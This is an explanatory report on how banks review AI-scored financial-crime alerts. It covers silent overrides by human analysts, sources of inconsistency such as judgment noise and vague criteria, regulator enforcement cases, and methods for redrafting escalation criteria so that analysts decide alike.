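# Consistent Review of AI-Flagged Financial Crime Alerts and the Control of Silent Overrides

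## How alerts are ranked, reviewed and overridden

Banks and payment firms must by law monitor their customers' transactions for signs of money laundering and other financial crime, and report suspicious activity to the authorities. A typical bank processes millions of transactions a day, far more than its staff could read, so software first picks out transactions, customers or name matches that look unusual and sends a notice of each, called an alert, to a human analyst. Most alerts turn out to have an innocent explanation. Jensen and Iosifidis (2023) report in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* that false alarms can make up over 98% of the total.

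Many firms therefore add a statistical model that gives each alert an AI score, an estimate of how likely the alert is to be worth passing to a more senior investigator. Analysts still make the decisions, but they don't always decide similar alerts alike, and they sometimes depart from the handling required for a score without leaving any record. Following a single alert from start to finish helps show where either can happen.

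### One alert, from rule to report

An American furniture dealer might deposit $9,200, $8,700 and $9,500 in cash within eight days. Banks in the United States must report every cash transaction above $10,000, so launderers split larger sums into deposits below that amount. Banks use monitoring rules to detect this pattern. *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a chapter of the manual for American bank examiners from the FFIEC, a council of bank supervisors, gives the example of a filter for cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000. Another filter adds up smaller sums, such as $3,000 at a time, that reach $30,000 over 15 days. The dealer's deposits would match the first filter, and the software would raise an alert. The rule is a simple if-then statement, so it cannot distinguish a launderer from a shop that has had a good week.

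Next comes the score. Jensen and Iosifidis write the general form as

F(x) = P(y = 1 | x),

where x stands for the known facts about a transaction, and y = 1 means that the bank should report it. If the bank needs a yes or a no, it picks a threshold and treats everything at or above it as a yes. The model learns F from past cases. Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, built one for DNB, Norway's largest bank, from about 1,100 variables covering the parties' backgrounds, two months of their account history, the transaction itself and the outcomes of earlier alerts about them. They trained it to predict whether the bank would report a transaction, which is not the same as whether anyone had laundered money. A score of this kind is really a forecast of what experienced staff would do.

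An analyst then does the first-level review. The alert arrives with the rule that raised it, the transactions and the customer's profile, and the analyst can look up earlier alerts and the bank's own guidance. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026), which proposes that a language model draft this review, lists three possible outcomes: dismiss the alert, keep monitoring, or escalate. The outcome the analyst records is called the disposition. With the furniture dealer, the analyst might find ten years of similar takings and dismiss the alert. If the deposits began the week after a new owner took over, the analyst would more likely escalate it to a senior investigator for a fuller review.

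At DNB, staff merged escalated alerts about the same party into one case, and experienced inspectors decided whether to report it. The data that Jullum and colleagues used for training, from April 2014 to June 2016, give some idea of how steeply the numbers fall. Of 14,385 transactions with alerts, 12,746 went no further than the first look. Another 1,036 reached a case that the bank did not report, and it reported 603, or about 4%. (The researchers had thinned the data to one alerted transaction per case, so these shares describe their sample and only roughly the bank's workload.)

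The last step is deciding whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities. One person or a committee makes and records the decision, under duties that vary by country. The FFIEC manual calls it "an inherently subjective judgment" and directs examiners to the bank's decision-making process more than to individual decisions. American banks have 30 calendar days to file, or 60 if they can't identify a suspect. This period starts when a review gives the bank reason to suspect something, not when the software raises the alert. Under the manual, banks should finish reviews in a reasonable time, but the filing deadline doesn't limit how long an alert can go unopened. A bank that wants its riskiest alerts opened within days has to set that deadline in its own policy.

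### What a score may do

The mildest use of a score is to order the queue so that analysts review the highest-scored alerts first. But when there are too few analysts to review every alert, the order determines which accounts get reviewed at all, as *Do Transaction-Level and Actor-Level AML Queues Agree?* (2026) points out.

A firm can go further and divide the scores into high, medium and low bands, each with a required treatment, such as a deadline or a second reviewer who has to agree before an alert closes. An alert's score then determines requirements that an analyst can either meet or fail to meet.

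The firm can also let the software close the lowest-scored alerts without human review. According to the Dutch Banking Association's white paper *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, banks in the Netherlands that do this as of 2026 set a probability threshold, automatically close every alert below it, and have staff check a random sample of the closed alerts. Analysts there still decide which reports to file.

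Gerlings and Constantiou (2022), in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, followed a European bank that tried two of these uses. Their 23 interviews date from August 2020 to August 2021, so the case shows early practice. The bank ran transactions through 70 to 100 rules, and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) scored alerts from some of the simpler rules on a scale of 1 to 100. In one version, the software closed the lowest-scored alerts, which cut the investigators' workload by about 20%. A dedicated team checked the closed alerts, which the investigators never saw.

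In the other version, nothing closed automatically. Each alert carried a high, medium or low label that both investigators and coordinators could see. The coordinators used the scores to assign the riskiest alerts first. The investigators kept the final decision, but one who had never looked closely at the numbers still said of the label, "This influences me quite a bit". One coordinator did not know what a low score meant. Gerlings and Constantiou saw a danger that investigators would put less effort into reviewing low-scored alerts. Their evidence was what staff told them, and they report no measurement of whether decisions changed.

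They describe no required treatment for any label. An investigator who closed a high-labelled alert after a quick look may have done poor work, but it is hard to call this an override, because no rule specified how high-labelled alerts had to be handled.

### A hypothetical bank

The running example is a hypothetical bank that has 40 analysts, gets 10,000 alerts a month and sets rules for handling each band. An analyst must open every high-band alert within two working days, and a second reviewer must sign before anyone closes it. The software does not close any alerts by itself.

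| Score band | Alerts a month | Share escalated | Escalated | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 700 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 6% | 180 | 2,820 |
| Low | 6,000 | 1% | 60 | 5,940 |
| All | 10,000 | 5.4% | 540 | 9,460 |

The score is informative but far from decisive. A high-band alert is thirty times as likely to end in escalation as a low-band one, but seven in ten high-band alerts close, and analysts still escalate 60 low-band alerts a month. If this bank let the software close the whole low band, its analysts would have 60% fewer alerts to review, but the bank would miss one escalation in nine.

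On average, 40 analysts have more than enough time for this work, assuming that a review takes 20 minutes and an analyst has six productive hours in a working day. Each analyst's 250 alerts a month take about 83 hours, or 14 of roughly 21 working days. Second reviews, 700 in total, add about one more day per analyst, even if each takes the full 20 minutes.

Averages can mislead because alerts may arrive in batches. An investigator at the bank in the 2022 study described a risk of work bunching into the first 10 to 12 days of the month. At the hypothetical bank, however, the high band comes to only 25 alerts per analyst a month, about a day and a half of first reviews. Even if they all arrived on one morning, analysts could open them within two days, provided that everyone was at work and took them first. If high-band alerts there miss the deadline, the order in which analysts work is a likelier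 cause than a shortage of analysts.

### Overrides, recorded and silent

An override occurs when a person handles an alert differently from how the firm's policy requires for its AI score. The override is silent unless someone records it as an override and gives a reason.

American supervisors long used a wider definition of an override. Their model risk guidance, as published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC, 2024), counted every case in which model output was "ignored, altered, or reversed" because of users' expert judgment. The purpose was to test the model, since something may be wrong with a model that its users keep reversing. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the older guidance in April 2026. Its sections on model use and monitoring do not define "override", so a firm now has to settle on its own definition.

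The narrower definition of an override suits alert review better. As the table shows, if every closure of a high-band alert counted as an override, the hypothetical bank would have 700 overrides a month, nearly all of them ordinary work. A 30% chance of escalation is a reason to review an alert promptly and carefully, not an instruction to escalate it. The required treatment makes that kind of review mandatory.

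If the furniture dealer's alert falls in the high band, it might close in three ways. In the first, the analyst opens it the next day, finds the takings normal for the season and proposes to close it, and a second reviewer reads the file and signs. The analyst may have disagreed with the score but has not overridden anything. In the second, the analyst closes the alert without the second reviewer's signature and notes that a senior investigator examined the same deposits last week in another case. This is an override with a recorded, and perhaps good, reason.

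In the third case, the analyst closes the alert without the second reviewer's signature and writes "cash business, no concerns". This is a silent override because the comment gives a reason for closing the alert but none for the missing second reviewer. The case is easy to miss because the file looks complete.

Under this definition, an analyst who escalates a low-band alert has not overridden the score, however low it was, because the low band at this bank carries no treatment that forbids escalation. The definition also doesn't depend on intent, so an analyst who forgets the second signature has departed from the required treatment, as has one who avoids it on purpose.

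Overrides take four forms, and only one of them involves closing anything.

Analysts work out of order when they take lower-band alerts while high-band ones wait. They might do this to clear easy alerts quickly, or because they know a particular type well. If policy requires analysts to follow the order, each departure from it is an override. The hypothetical bank sets only a deadline, so working out of order there becomes an override when it causes a high-band alert to wait past its second working day.

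Closing without the required treatment is the case of the missing signature.

An override can also come through a change to an alert's priority or owner. If someone moves the dealer's alert from high to medium, the two-day deadline and the second signature no longer apply, and an analyst can later close it alone without breaking any rule. Moving it to an owner whose queue restarts the clock has a similar effect. Such a change is an override if it removes a treatment that the original score required, so reassigning an alert because someone is ill or a specialist is needed is not necessarily one. The reviewing analyst need not be involved. At the bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied, coordinators set priorities and distributed the alerts, and under a similar arrangement elsewhere, coordinators would be the ones making this kind of override.

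The remaining form of override is leaving an alert to age unopened, without anyone specifically choosing other work over it. This override is silent unless a manager records the reason, such as a staff shortage, against the alert. The alert may have no disposition, in which case anyone who reviews only closed alerts will not find it.

"Silent" describes only how an override was recorded, not whether it was a mistake. The analyst who skipped the signature may have been right about the furniture dealer.

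### Consistency and accuracy

A team's dispositions are inconsistent if an alert's outcome depends on who reviews it, and inaccurate if the outcome is wrong, whoever reviews it.

A team can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. If all 40 analysts have learned that furniture dealers handle a lot of cash and that alerts about them are a waste of time, every analyst would close a dealer's alert, the second reviewer would sign off, and a later check by a colleague with the same training would find nothing wrong, even if the dealer was laundering money. The score may not reveal the mistake either, because a model trained on that team's past decisions will tend to give such alerts low scores. Its agreement with the analysts would then be little evidence that they are right, since it largely reflects their own earlier decisions.

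Accuracy is also much harder to observe. Jullum and colleagues note that a bank rarely finds out whether a suspect was guilty, and argue that guilt is the wrong target anyway, since the bank's task is to say what is suspicious. Gerlings and Constantiou cite estimates that about 5% of alert investigations lead to a SAR and that law enforcement investigates about 10% of SARs. On those figures, perhaps 50 of the hypothetical bank's 10,000 monthly alerts would ever reach an outside investigator, and none of the 9,460 that its analysts closed would be among them. The bank's own records don't solve this problem. The Dutch Banking Association says there is "no gold standard for labels" and that a filed report is not necessarily a more accurate label than an internal escalation. The workable standard is probably whether a careful investigator with the full facts, applying the bank's written criteria,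 would have escalated the alert.

A bank can measure consistency without knowing the right answers, by giving the same alerts to two analysts and comparing their decisions. The comparison also gives a minimum error rate. If each alert has one right disposition, close or escalate, then exactly one analyst is wrong whenever the two disagree. So if they disagree on a share d of alerts, their average error rate is at least d/2. Disagreement on 10% of alerts means that at least 5% of their decisions were wrong, though it doesn't show which ones. Even agreement on every alert doesn't limit the error rate, because both analysts can make the same mistake.

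The weak point in that arithmetic is the assumption that there is one right answer. The assumption may not hold for the final decision to file a SAR, which the FFIEC manual treats as subjective. It is more plausible for escalation, because a bank can write down in advance what an analyst must pass on, and clearer rules make it more plausible still.

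## Why similar alerts get different decisions

Two careful analysts can agree on every fact in a file and still disagree about whether to escalate the alert. Often neither has made an obvious mistake, because the rule they are applying doesn't settle the case.

### From the legal test to a private threshold

Most countries base their reporting laws on recommendations from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body. The usual test is whether staff have "reasonable grounds to suspect" that a transaction may involve the proceeds of crime, as Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues explain in *The anti-money laundering risk assessment* (2023).

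The test does not define "suspect" as a probability, so one analyst might suspect laundering at a 5% chance and another only at 50%. FATF guidance is also ambiguous. Ogbeide and colleagues read it as allowing a bank to report a transaction either because laundering is likely or because the consequences would be severe if it were laundering. An analyst who thinks mostly about likelihood and a colleague who thinks mostly about consequences can therefore both claim to be following the guidance.

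A bank could settle the matter in its own procedures. But if the procedure only repeats the legal wording, analysts are no better off, and they still have to close or escalate every alert. A simple model shows what goes into that choice. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that an alert really involves laundering at p, counts a missed launderer as a cost M and counts a needless escalation as a cost F. Escalating is then the better choice when

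pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

An analyst who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a needless escalation should escalate any alert with more than a 10% chance of being financial crime, while one who thinks it is three times as bad should wait for 25%. Hardly any analyst calculates this, but each has some point at which they are suspicious enough to escalate. If the bank never says how bad a miss is, its 40 analysts may have 40 different thresholds.

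### The furniture dealer's alert, decided twice

Suppose the bank's procedure tells analysts to escalate activity that is "unusual for the customer and has no reasonable explanation". The furniture dealer made three cash deposits totaling $27,400 in eight days, but the shop normally deposits about $6,000 a week. Its website advertises a clearance sale for those eight days, but the owner made one of the deposits at a branch across town.

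One analyst reasons that $27,400 is a lot for this shop, but that a clearance sale brings in cash. The activity is unusual but has a reasonable explanation, so the analyst proposes to close the alert.

Another analyst accepts that the sale explains the total but doesn't think it explains the pattern. All three deposits fall within $1,300 of the $10,000 reporting limit without exceeding it, and the owner had no obvious reason to use the other branch. This analyst escalates because the activity is unusual and part of it has no reasonable explanation.

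Both have followed the procedure, so a manager who checked either file against it would find nothing wrong. Ordinary quality assurance can therefore miss this sort of inconsistency. The procedure doesn't specify whether an explanation has to cover the pattern as well as the amount, or whether a web page is enough to support it. Both gaps could be fixed by better drafting.

The bank requires a second signature to close high-band alerts. This makes it stricter, but the outcome still depends on who reviews the alert, because the second reviewer has a private threshold too. If half the analysts would close this alert, and a refusal to sign means escalation, the alert has a 50% chance of closing with one reviewer and a 25% chance with two independent reviewers. In practice, the second reviewer reads the first analyst's reasoning and may be inclined to agree, so the true figure is probably between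 the two.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein gave names to the ways in which such judgments vary. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies their scheme to cancer treatment, sets out the definitions. Level noise is a consistent difference between people, such as one analyst being stricter than another across the board. Pattern noise arises when people respond differently to particular cases, for example because one worries about cash and another about foreign transfers. Occasion noise is variation within one person, who might close an alert on Tuesday and escalate an identical one on Friday. It counts as a part of pattern noise, and the quantities combine as squares:

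system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

Four invented analysts show why the difference matters. Each reviews equal numbers of two alert types, which the bank assigns at random.

| Analyst | Cash-deposit alerts escalated | Foreign-transfer alerts escalated | All alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| D | 10% | 50% | 30% |

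A and B differ in level. C and D have the same overall rate, but C is five times as likely as D to escalate a cash alert. Measured in percentage points, level noise² is 50 and pattern noise² is 200, for a total of 250. A manager who looked only at the last column would see just the level noise, a fifth of that total, and would conclude that C and D were interchangeable.

In the threshold model, level noise comes mostly from different thresholds and pattern noise from different estimates of p. Ogbeide and colleagues expected experienced staff to rely on a few broad risk categories, such as the customer's country, and novices to consider many more details. If so, mixing experience levels on a team would itself create pattern noise.

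Evidence from outside alert review suggests that differences in weighting can be large. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) found that much of the variation in expert ratings of published research came from the judges, who differed systematically in how they weighed the criteria. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) found that four language models agreed almost perfectly on material with clear answers, with scores of 0.92 to 0.99 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. On regulatory text, the scores fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. No model was uniformly the most cautious, so a single strict model does not explain the disagreement. Language models are not analysts, but the result fits the idea that unclear rules produce disagreement even among reviewers who agree well on clear material.

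The best evidence for occasion noise comes from other professions. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016, *Harvard Business Review*) reports that software developers who estimated the same task on two separate days gave figures that differed by 71% on average. When pathologists assessed the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their ratings was only 0.61, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

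### Noise audits in insurance and finance

The same article reports two noise audits that Kahneman and colleagues ran at unnamed financial firms. In a noise audit, a whole team independently judges the same cases. Managers wrote realistic case files, and about 70 professionals at one firm and 50 at the other each spent roughly half a day putting dollar amounts on two to four cases, as they would in normal work. Everyone took part on the same day to keep word of the exercise from spreading, and the organisers did not tell participants that it was about reliability.

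For each pair of employees, the organisers then divided the difference between their two amounts by the average of the two. If one says $600 and the other $1,000, the result is $400 divided by $800, or 50%. Executives had expected 5% to 10%, but the average result was 48% over six cases at the first firm and 60% over four cases at the second.

Experience did not help. Among staff with at least five years in the job, the figures were 46% and 62%. According to the article, long practice makes people more confident, but it makes them more accurate only when they find out quickly whether they were right, which alert analysts rarely do.

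Kahneman traces his interest in noise to an audit at an insurance company, in remarks quoted by the blog Conversable Economist in *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019). About 50 underwriters, the staff who set premiums, priced routine cases of insuring financial firms against fraud. *Noise*, his 2021 book with Sibony and Sunstein, gives figures for an insurer's underwriters and for the claims adjusters who decide payouts. The median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for adjusters, according to *How noisy is your company* in the magazine strategy+business, while 828 executives from various industries had expected 10%. With a 55% difference, two underwriters might quote $7,250 and $12,750 for the same policy. Kahneman and Sibony also told McKinsey Quarterly about an investment firm whose analysts differed by 44% on average when given the same data.

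A 55% gap in premiums doesn't mean that analysts would split on 55% of alerts. A premium can take any value, so two underwriters almost never agree exactly, whereas an analyst has only a few outcomes to choose from. Two analysts with quite different estimates of p will both close an alert if each estimate falls below that analyst's threshold.

At the hypothetical bank, the share of alerts on which analysts can disagree depends heavily on the band. Two analysts who each escalate 1% of low-band alerts can disagree on at most 2% of them, even if they never escalate the same alert. In the high band, where each escalates 30%, they can disagree on up to 60%, and would disagree on 42% if their choices were unrelated. The high band, where inconsistency matters most, therefore has the most room for it per alert, but an average over all alerts would largely hide this.

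### Experiments with financial crime analysts

Very few experiments have tested financial crime analysts, and there seems to be no published noise audit of their decisions. Ogbeide and colleagues likewise found few studies of how individuals judge money-laundering risk.

Their own experiment is the most relevant. They gave anti-money-laundering experts and novices short descriptions of real transactions, only some of which had led to convictions for money laundering, and asked for probabilities. They could then check calibration, meaning whether events that a person gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Both groups were overconfident, the experts slightly more so, and the novices were correct slightly more often.

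The experiment measured accuracy, not how often two experts would disagree about the same alert. It also used convictions as its standard of truth, although a bank has to judge suspicion, not guilt. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a bank can fix inconsistency by having its most senior analyst settle every dispute. Overconfidence may also make inconsistency harder to notice, because someone who is sure of an answer has little reason to ask what a colleague would have done.

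*A Study on Bank Officers Judgement in Filtering Money Laundering Risk* (2019) took a broader approach, using 185 responses to examine how individual, contextual and organisational factors influence bank officers' judgement. This is closer to the causes of noise, but the study also did not compare two people's decisions on the same live alert.

Researchers who need such data have had to use assumed values. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, simulates a team of analysts who take a median of six minutes per case, a figure the paper labels an assumption with "no public source". It also assumes that analysts stop 85% of the fraudulent alerts in which a criminal has taken over an account, but only 55% of those in which a criminal has talked the victim into paying. Nobody has measured this gap, but it is plausible because a takeover leaves traces on the device used, while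 a tricked customer authorises the payment.

### Pressures that move the threshold

Managers often blame inconsistency on workload or fear of the regulator. Either might be the cause, but only if it affects some analysts more than others or varies over time. Steady pressure that affects all 40 analysts equally makes the whole team stricter or more lenient, but not less consistent.

Workload targets could also lead analysts to decide similar alerts differently, although this is conjecture and evidence on alert analysts is missing. An analyst at the hypothetical bank who spends 20 minutes on each review can finish 18 alerts in a day with six productive hours. If writing up an escalation takes another 40 minutes, each escalation uses the time of two more reviews. An analyst who is behind late in the day then has a reason to find the clearance sale a convincing explanation. Closing a high-band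 alert also takes extra time because it needs a second signature, so the same target might tempt an analyst to skip the signature.

Fatigue is a likely source of occasion noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise* lists fatigue and time pressure among the temporary influences on doctors' judgment, and Kahneman and colleagues mention mood, the weather and the time since a person's last meal. It is unknown whether tired analysts close more alerts or escalate more.

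The order of cases is a more speculative explanation still. After reviewing twenty innocent shops, an analyst might find a mildly odd one alarming, or might have stopped expecting to find anything. These reactions would have opposite effects on suspicion, so a bank should test for an order effect before assuming one.

Fear of blame should push analysts towards escalation, because a needless escalation does them little harm and missing a launderer could end their career. This fear raises M in the threshold model. Ogbeide and colleagues found that their experts preferred false alarms to misses, but the novices had the same preference, which suggests that it doesn't depend on having a compliance job to lose. Ogbeide and colleagues treat the preference as a sign of overconfidence. Fear may add to it, perhaps more for an analyst who has just been through a regulator's inspection than for a new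 recruit, but this is a guess.

Distrust of the score has somewhat better support. *(De)Noise* (2024), on inconsistency between human decision-makers, cites a 2015 paper in which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Alert analysts often see what look like mistakes, since even in the hypothetical bank's high band they close seven alerts in ten. An analyst there gets 25 high-band alerts a month and, if outcomes are independent, has about an 82% chance of closing at least five in a row during that month. Such a run is to be expected with a 30% escalation rate, so it is not evidence against the score, but it may still make an analyst trust the score less. Because analysts see these runs at different times, their trust in the score could come to differ by chance alone.

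Inconsistent decisions can also affect later scores. The model that Jullum and colleagues built for DNB used the outcomes of earlier alerts about a customer to score new ones. With such a model, the furniture dealer's next score would depend partly on which analyst reviewed this alert. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) raise a similar worry about cyber-security alerts. In 74,909 alerts with analysts' verdicts, the monitoring software's category alone separated threats from harmless alerts almost perfectly. They advise checking whether past verdicts shaped those categories, and whether the categories vary with the analyst or the shift.

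### Monzo's "undecided" alerts

Enforcement cases give real examples of unclear criteria. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, fined the online bank Monzo £21.1 million in July 2025. Much of the case concerns how Monzo took on customers, but the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) also covers how it reviewed transaction-monitoring alerts between October 2018 and August 2020.

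In late 2019 an outside reviewer hired by Monzo found no document explaining how to investigate an alert. Staff could also change a customer's risk rating at their own discretion, with no framework for doing so. A year later a second expert, whom the FCA had required Monzo to appoint, found that the guidance still did not explain how much weight to give the different facts in an alert. Without that guidance, reviewers are likely to weigh the same facts differently, which produces pattern noise.

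The expert also found that Monzo's system did not mark which transactions had triggered an alert, so reviewers had to work it out themselves. Two reviewers with the same thresholds could reach different decisions because they were looking at different payments.

Monzo let reviewers close alerts as "undecided" if they saw something unusual but could not articulate a clear suspicion. As an example, the FCA cites Monzo's own records, which put 45% of transaction-monitoring alerts in this category in the first half of 2019. The law firm Mishcon de Reya writes in its summary of the case that reviewers closed nearly half of alerts this way, but the figure covers only those six months, and staff escalated some undecided alerts. The figure does not measure inconsistency, since reviewers could all have applied the label in the same way, but it suggests that they often could not reach a decision using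 the available criteria.

A small re-review gives more direct evidence. The FCA's appointed expert looked at 30 cases that Monzo's staff had not escalated, 20 from automatic alerts and ten from staff referrals or other investigations, and disagreed with the outcome of 14. In five of those, the expert objected that the reviewer had chosen "undecided" when a definite answer was available. In eight, about a quarter of the sample, the disagreement was clearly about escalation, because the expert found that the reviewer had not considered the case adequately and could have escalated it. The sample is very small. Even if the expert chose the cases at random, which the FCA does not state, 14 out of 30 would be compatible with a true disagreement rate anywhere from about 30% to 64%. The expert also presumably knew the original outcomes during the re-review.

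Screening for politicians and other prominent people, whom banks must check more closely, had a similar weakness. Monzo relied on an outside supplier's classification and had no definition of its own. When it later reviewed 461 customers labelled this way, it removed the label from 145 because they had never met the definition.

The case also shows distrust of a noisy alarm, though by the firm as a whole. Monzo's searches for bad press about customers produced so many false matches that, at times, staff reviewed a match for a personal customer only if there was another warning sign. Monzo had documented the risk that staff could leave serious reports unread as a result.

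None of this proves that anyone overrode an AI score. The alerts came from monitoring rules, and the FCA does not describe any score that required reviewers to handle an alert in a particular way.

### Escalation at Dinosaur Merchant Bank

Dinosaur Merchant Bank, a London broker, had a clear escalation rule, but some staff did not follow it. The FCA fined the firm £338,000 in March 2026 for failures between June 2024 and May 2025. The failures concerned market abuse, such as trading on inside information, for which the legal test is "reasonable suspicion". The main failure was technical, as trades from a new system did not reach the surveillance software for four months.

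The firm's policy required staff to report any suspicious trade to the head of compliance, who would decide whether to notify the FCA. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2026), brokers on two trading desks instead went to their desk head, who decided whether to tell compliance. Nobody recorded the concerns that the desk heads did not pass on. Two brokers with the same concern could therefore get different results depending on which desk they worked on, and the firm could not count how often that happened.

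This resembles a silent override because staff departed from the required handling and left no trace. But it does not prove an AI override, since the concerns came from the brokers' own observation of trades, not from a score.

The firm also had no written procedure for handling automatic alerts until December 2024. A monthly quality check covered only alerts that had gone to further investigation and those the software classed as high risk, and no document explained what "high risk" meant. A reviewer could close any other alert at first review without the monthly check covering it.

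One firm wrongly closed a set of alerts simply because staff misread the date of a news story. In June 2024, a client bought shares they had no history of trading, hours before the press reported a takeover bid, and sold them the next day at a profit of £433,685. The software raised alerts about the trading, though not for insider dealing. Staff concluded that the client had bought after the news came out and closed the alerts. The firm reported the trades only after the FCA asked about them. A more precise definition of suspicion would not have prevented this mistake about the order of events.

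## Writing escalation criteria that analysts apply alike

The two analysts who disagreed about the furniture dealer were both following the bank's procedure, so telling them to follow it more carefully would change nothing. The bank needs to rewrite the procedure. In the FFIEC manual, American examiners ask for "a clear and defined escalation process", but a process can specify who passes an alert to whom without specifying which facts should make an analyst pass it on.

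The bank's vague wording closely follows the law. One of the American tests for a SAR is whether a transaction is out of character for the customer and has no reasonable explanation that the bank knows of after examining the facts. Wording like that has to cover every customer of every bank, but a single bank can write far more specific criteria.

### From a disagreement to a draft

The best starting point for escalation criteria is a set of past alerts on which analysts disagreed, because a committee that starts without examples may spend its time on questions nobody disputes. The hypothetical bank's records already include closures that a second reviewer refused to sign, reviews that quality assurance reversed, and repeat alerts about one customer that ended differently. A cleaner way to find disagreements is to have two analysts separately review the same past alerts. If they disagree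 on 20% of high-band alerts, 200 of those alerts will yield 40 disagreements, while 200 low-band alerts would yield four at most.

The bank then has to find out why each pair disagreed. Before the two analysts talk, each writes down the one fact that, if different, would have changed their decision. In the dealer's case, one would name the clearance sale and the other the branch across town. Sometimes one analyst will have opened a record that the other didn't, and a list of evidence to check should fix that. If both saw the same facts but weighed them differently, they need a criterion. A few disagreements will be simple mistakes, like the misread date at Dinosaur Merchant Bank, which better-written criteria won't prevent.

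Someone with authority now has to settle the point. A vote among the analysts is a poor way to do it, because the majority view may only be a shared habit, and weighing a missed case against a needless escalation is a policy decision. Whoever decides writes the criterion and attaches examples of alerts that should and should not be escalated. The most useful pairs of examples differ in a single fact, so the analyst can see which fact matters.

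Analysts who took no part in the drafting then independently apply the criterion to alerts they have never seen. The bank compares their agreement with the earlier level, usually using kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It should also check how many alerts they escalated, because a criterion such as "Escalate every cash alert" would produce perfect agreement but give investigators too many cases to handle. If the result is poor, the bank revises the wording and tests it on fresh alerts, because by then the analysts will have discussed the old ones.

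Even a tiny trial of the criteria can expose a question that two analysts read differently. In *Effectiveness of wearable technology‐based physical activity interventions for adults*, a review of medical research, the two reviewers tried their quality criteria on three articles before rating the rest. A trial that small can't show that agreement has improved. Even with 50 alerts in each test, a fall from ten disagreements to five could easily be chance.

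Training probably matters as well as wording. *Effect of standardized training on the reliability* compared four newcomers' ratings of bias in 56 clinical trials with those of two experienced raters. The newcomers had received either minimal training in the rating tool or intensive training with standardised instructions. Kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.81 across the tool's items after minimal training, and from 0.41 to 0.90 after intensive training. With only four newcomers, though, the intensively trained group may have had better raters to begin with.

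### One vague criterion, redrafted

"Escalate if activity is unusual for the customer" could be rewritten as follows for cash deposits by a business. The figures are illustrative, and a bank would choose its own after counting how many past alerts each would have caught.

| | Amount | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Cash deposits in the alert period are more than twice the customer's 12-month average, or more than twice what similar businesses deposit | Two or more cash deposits of $8,000 to $10,000 within ten days, plus a sign that the customer arranged them to stay under the reporting limit, such as an unfamiliar branch, one day's takings split in two, or a question to staff about the limit |
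| What can explain it | A sale, a season or a change in the business that accounts for the increase | An ordinary reason for that sign |
| Evidence to check | A year of cash deposits, card takings for the same days, the customer's profile | Time and branch of each deposit, notes from branch staff, earlier alerts |

The analyst escalates if either condition holds and the evidence doesn't support an explanation for that condition. An explanation for the amount does not count as an explanation for the pattern.

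The criterion includes a comparison with similar businesses because a customer's own history can be misleading. The FFIEC manual gives the example of a check-cashing business that deposits large sums of cash, when such a business would normally withdraw cash to pay its customers. If the business has always done this, the deposits are not unusual for it, and an analyst applying the old criterion would not escalate them.

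The dealer normally deposits $6,000 a week, or about $6,900 in eight days, so $27,400 is about four times the usual amount. The advertised sale might explain that, but the web page shows only that the shop announced one. Card takings are better evidence, since a real sale should increase them too. If they also rose fourfold, the sale would explain the amount but not why the owner took one of three deposits just under the limit to a branch across town, so both analysts would now escalate. The matching example of an alert to close could be the same dealer with the same deposits, plus a note that the usual branch was shut that day, which would lead both analysts to close it.

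The criterion also needs a rule for missing evidence, or one analyst will treat a gap as harmless and another as suspicious. *The effectiveness of preoperative rehabilitation programmes on postoperative outcomes* describes how RoB 2, the 2019 version of the clinical-trial tool, lets reviewers answer its questions with "no information" as well as with degrees of yes and no. An analyst could do the same, then ask for the missing item if it might change the outcome. Until it arrives, an explanation that depends on it does not count. Escalating every alert with a gap would produce too many escalations. If one in ten of the 9,460 alerts that the hypothetical bank closes each month lacked something, the bank would add 946 escalations to its usual 540.

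### Rules, points or separate judgements

The redrafted criterion is mostly a fixed rule. Such rules are quick to apply and easy to check, but they give poor results in borderline cases. For example, two deposits of $7,950 fall outside the pattern condition, however odd they look otherwise.

A points checklist can add weak signs together. Suppose a doubled amount scores 2, deposits near the limit 2, an unfamiliar branch 1 and a recent change of owner 2, while a supported explanation subtracts 2, and analysts escalate at 4. The dealer scores 2 + 2 + 1 − 2 = 3, so the alert closes. The sale cancels the points for the amount, leaving 3 for the pattern, which the redrafted criterion would escalate on its own. The bank could lower the threshold to 3, but then a recent change of owner and an unfamiliar branch would be enough, even if the deposits were ordinary. Overlap with the AI score is a harder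 problem. If the model already uses deposit sizes and branches, a high points total and a high AI score largely count the same evidence twice.

The third format has the analyst rate each factor separately before making an overall decision. Kahneman and his co-authors recommend it for business decisions in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review), mainly to keep a first impression from influencing later judgments. For example, an analyst who sees the sale page first may well find the odd branch innocent. They suggest rating against known past cases, since people can read a word like "strong" in different ways. The examples attached to a criterion could serve as those cases. They advise against fixed weights, partly because factors can interact, and suggest looking at make-or-break factors first.

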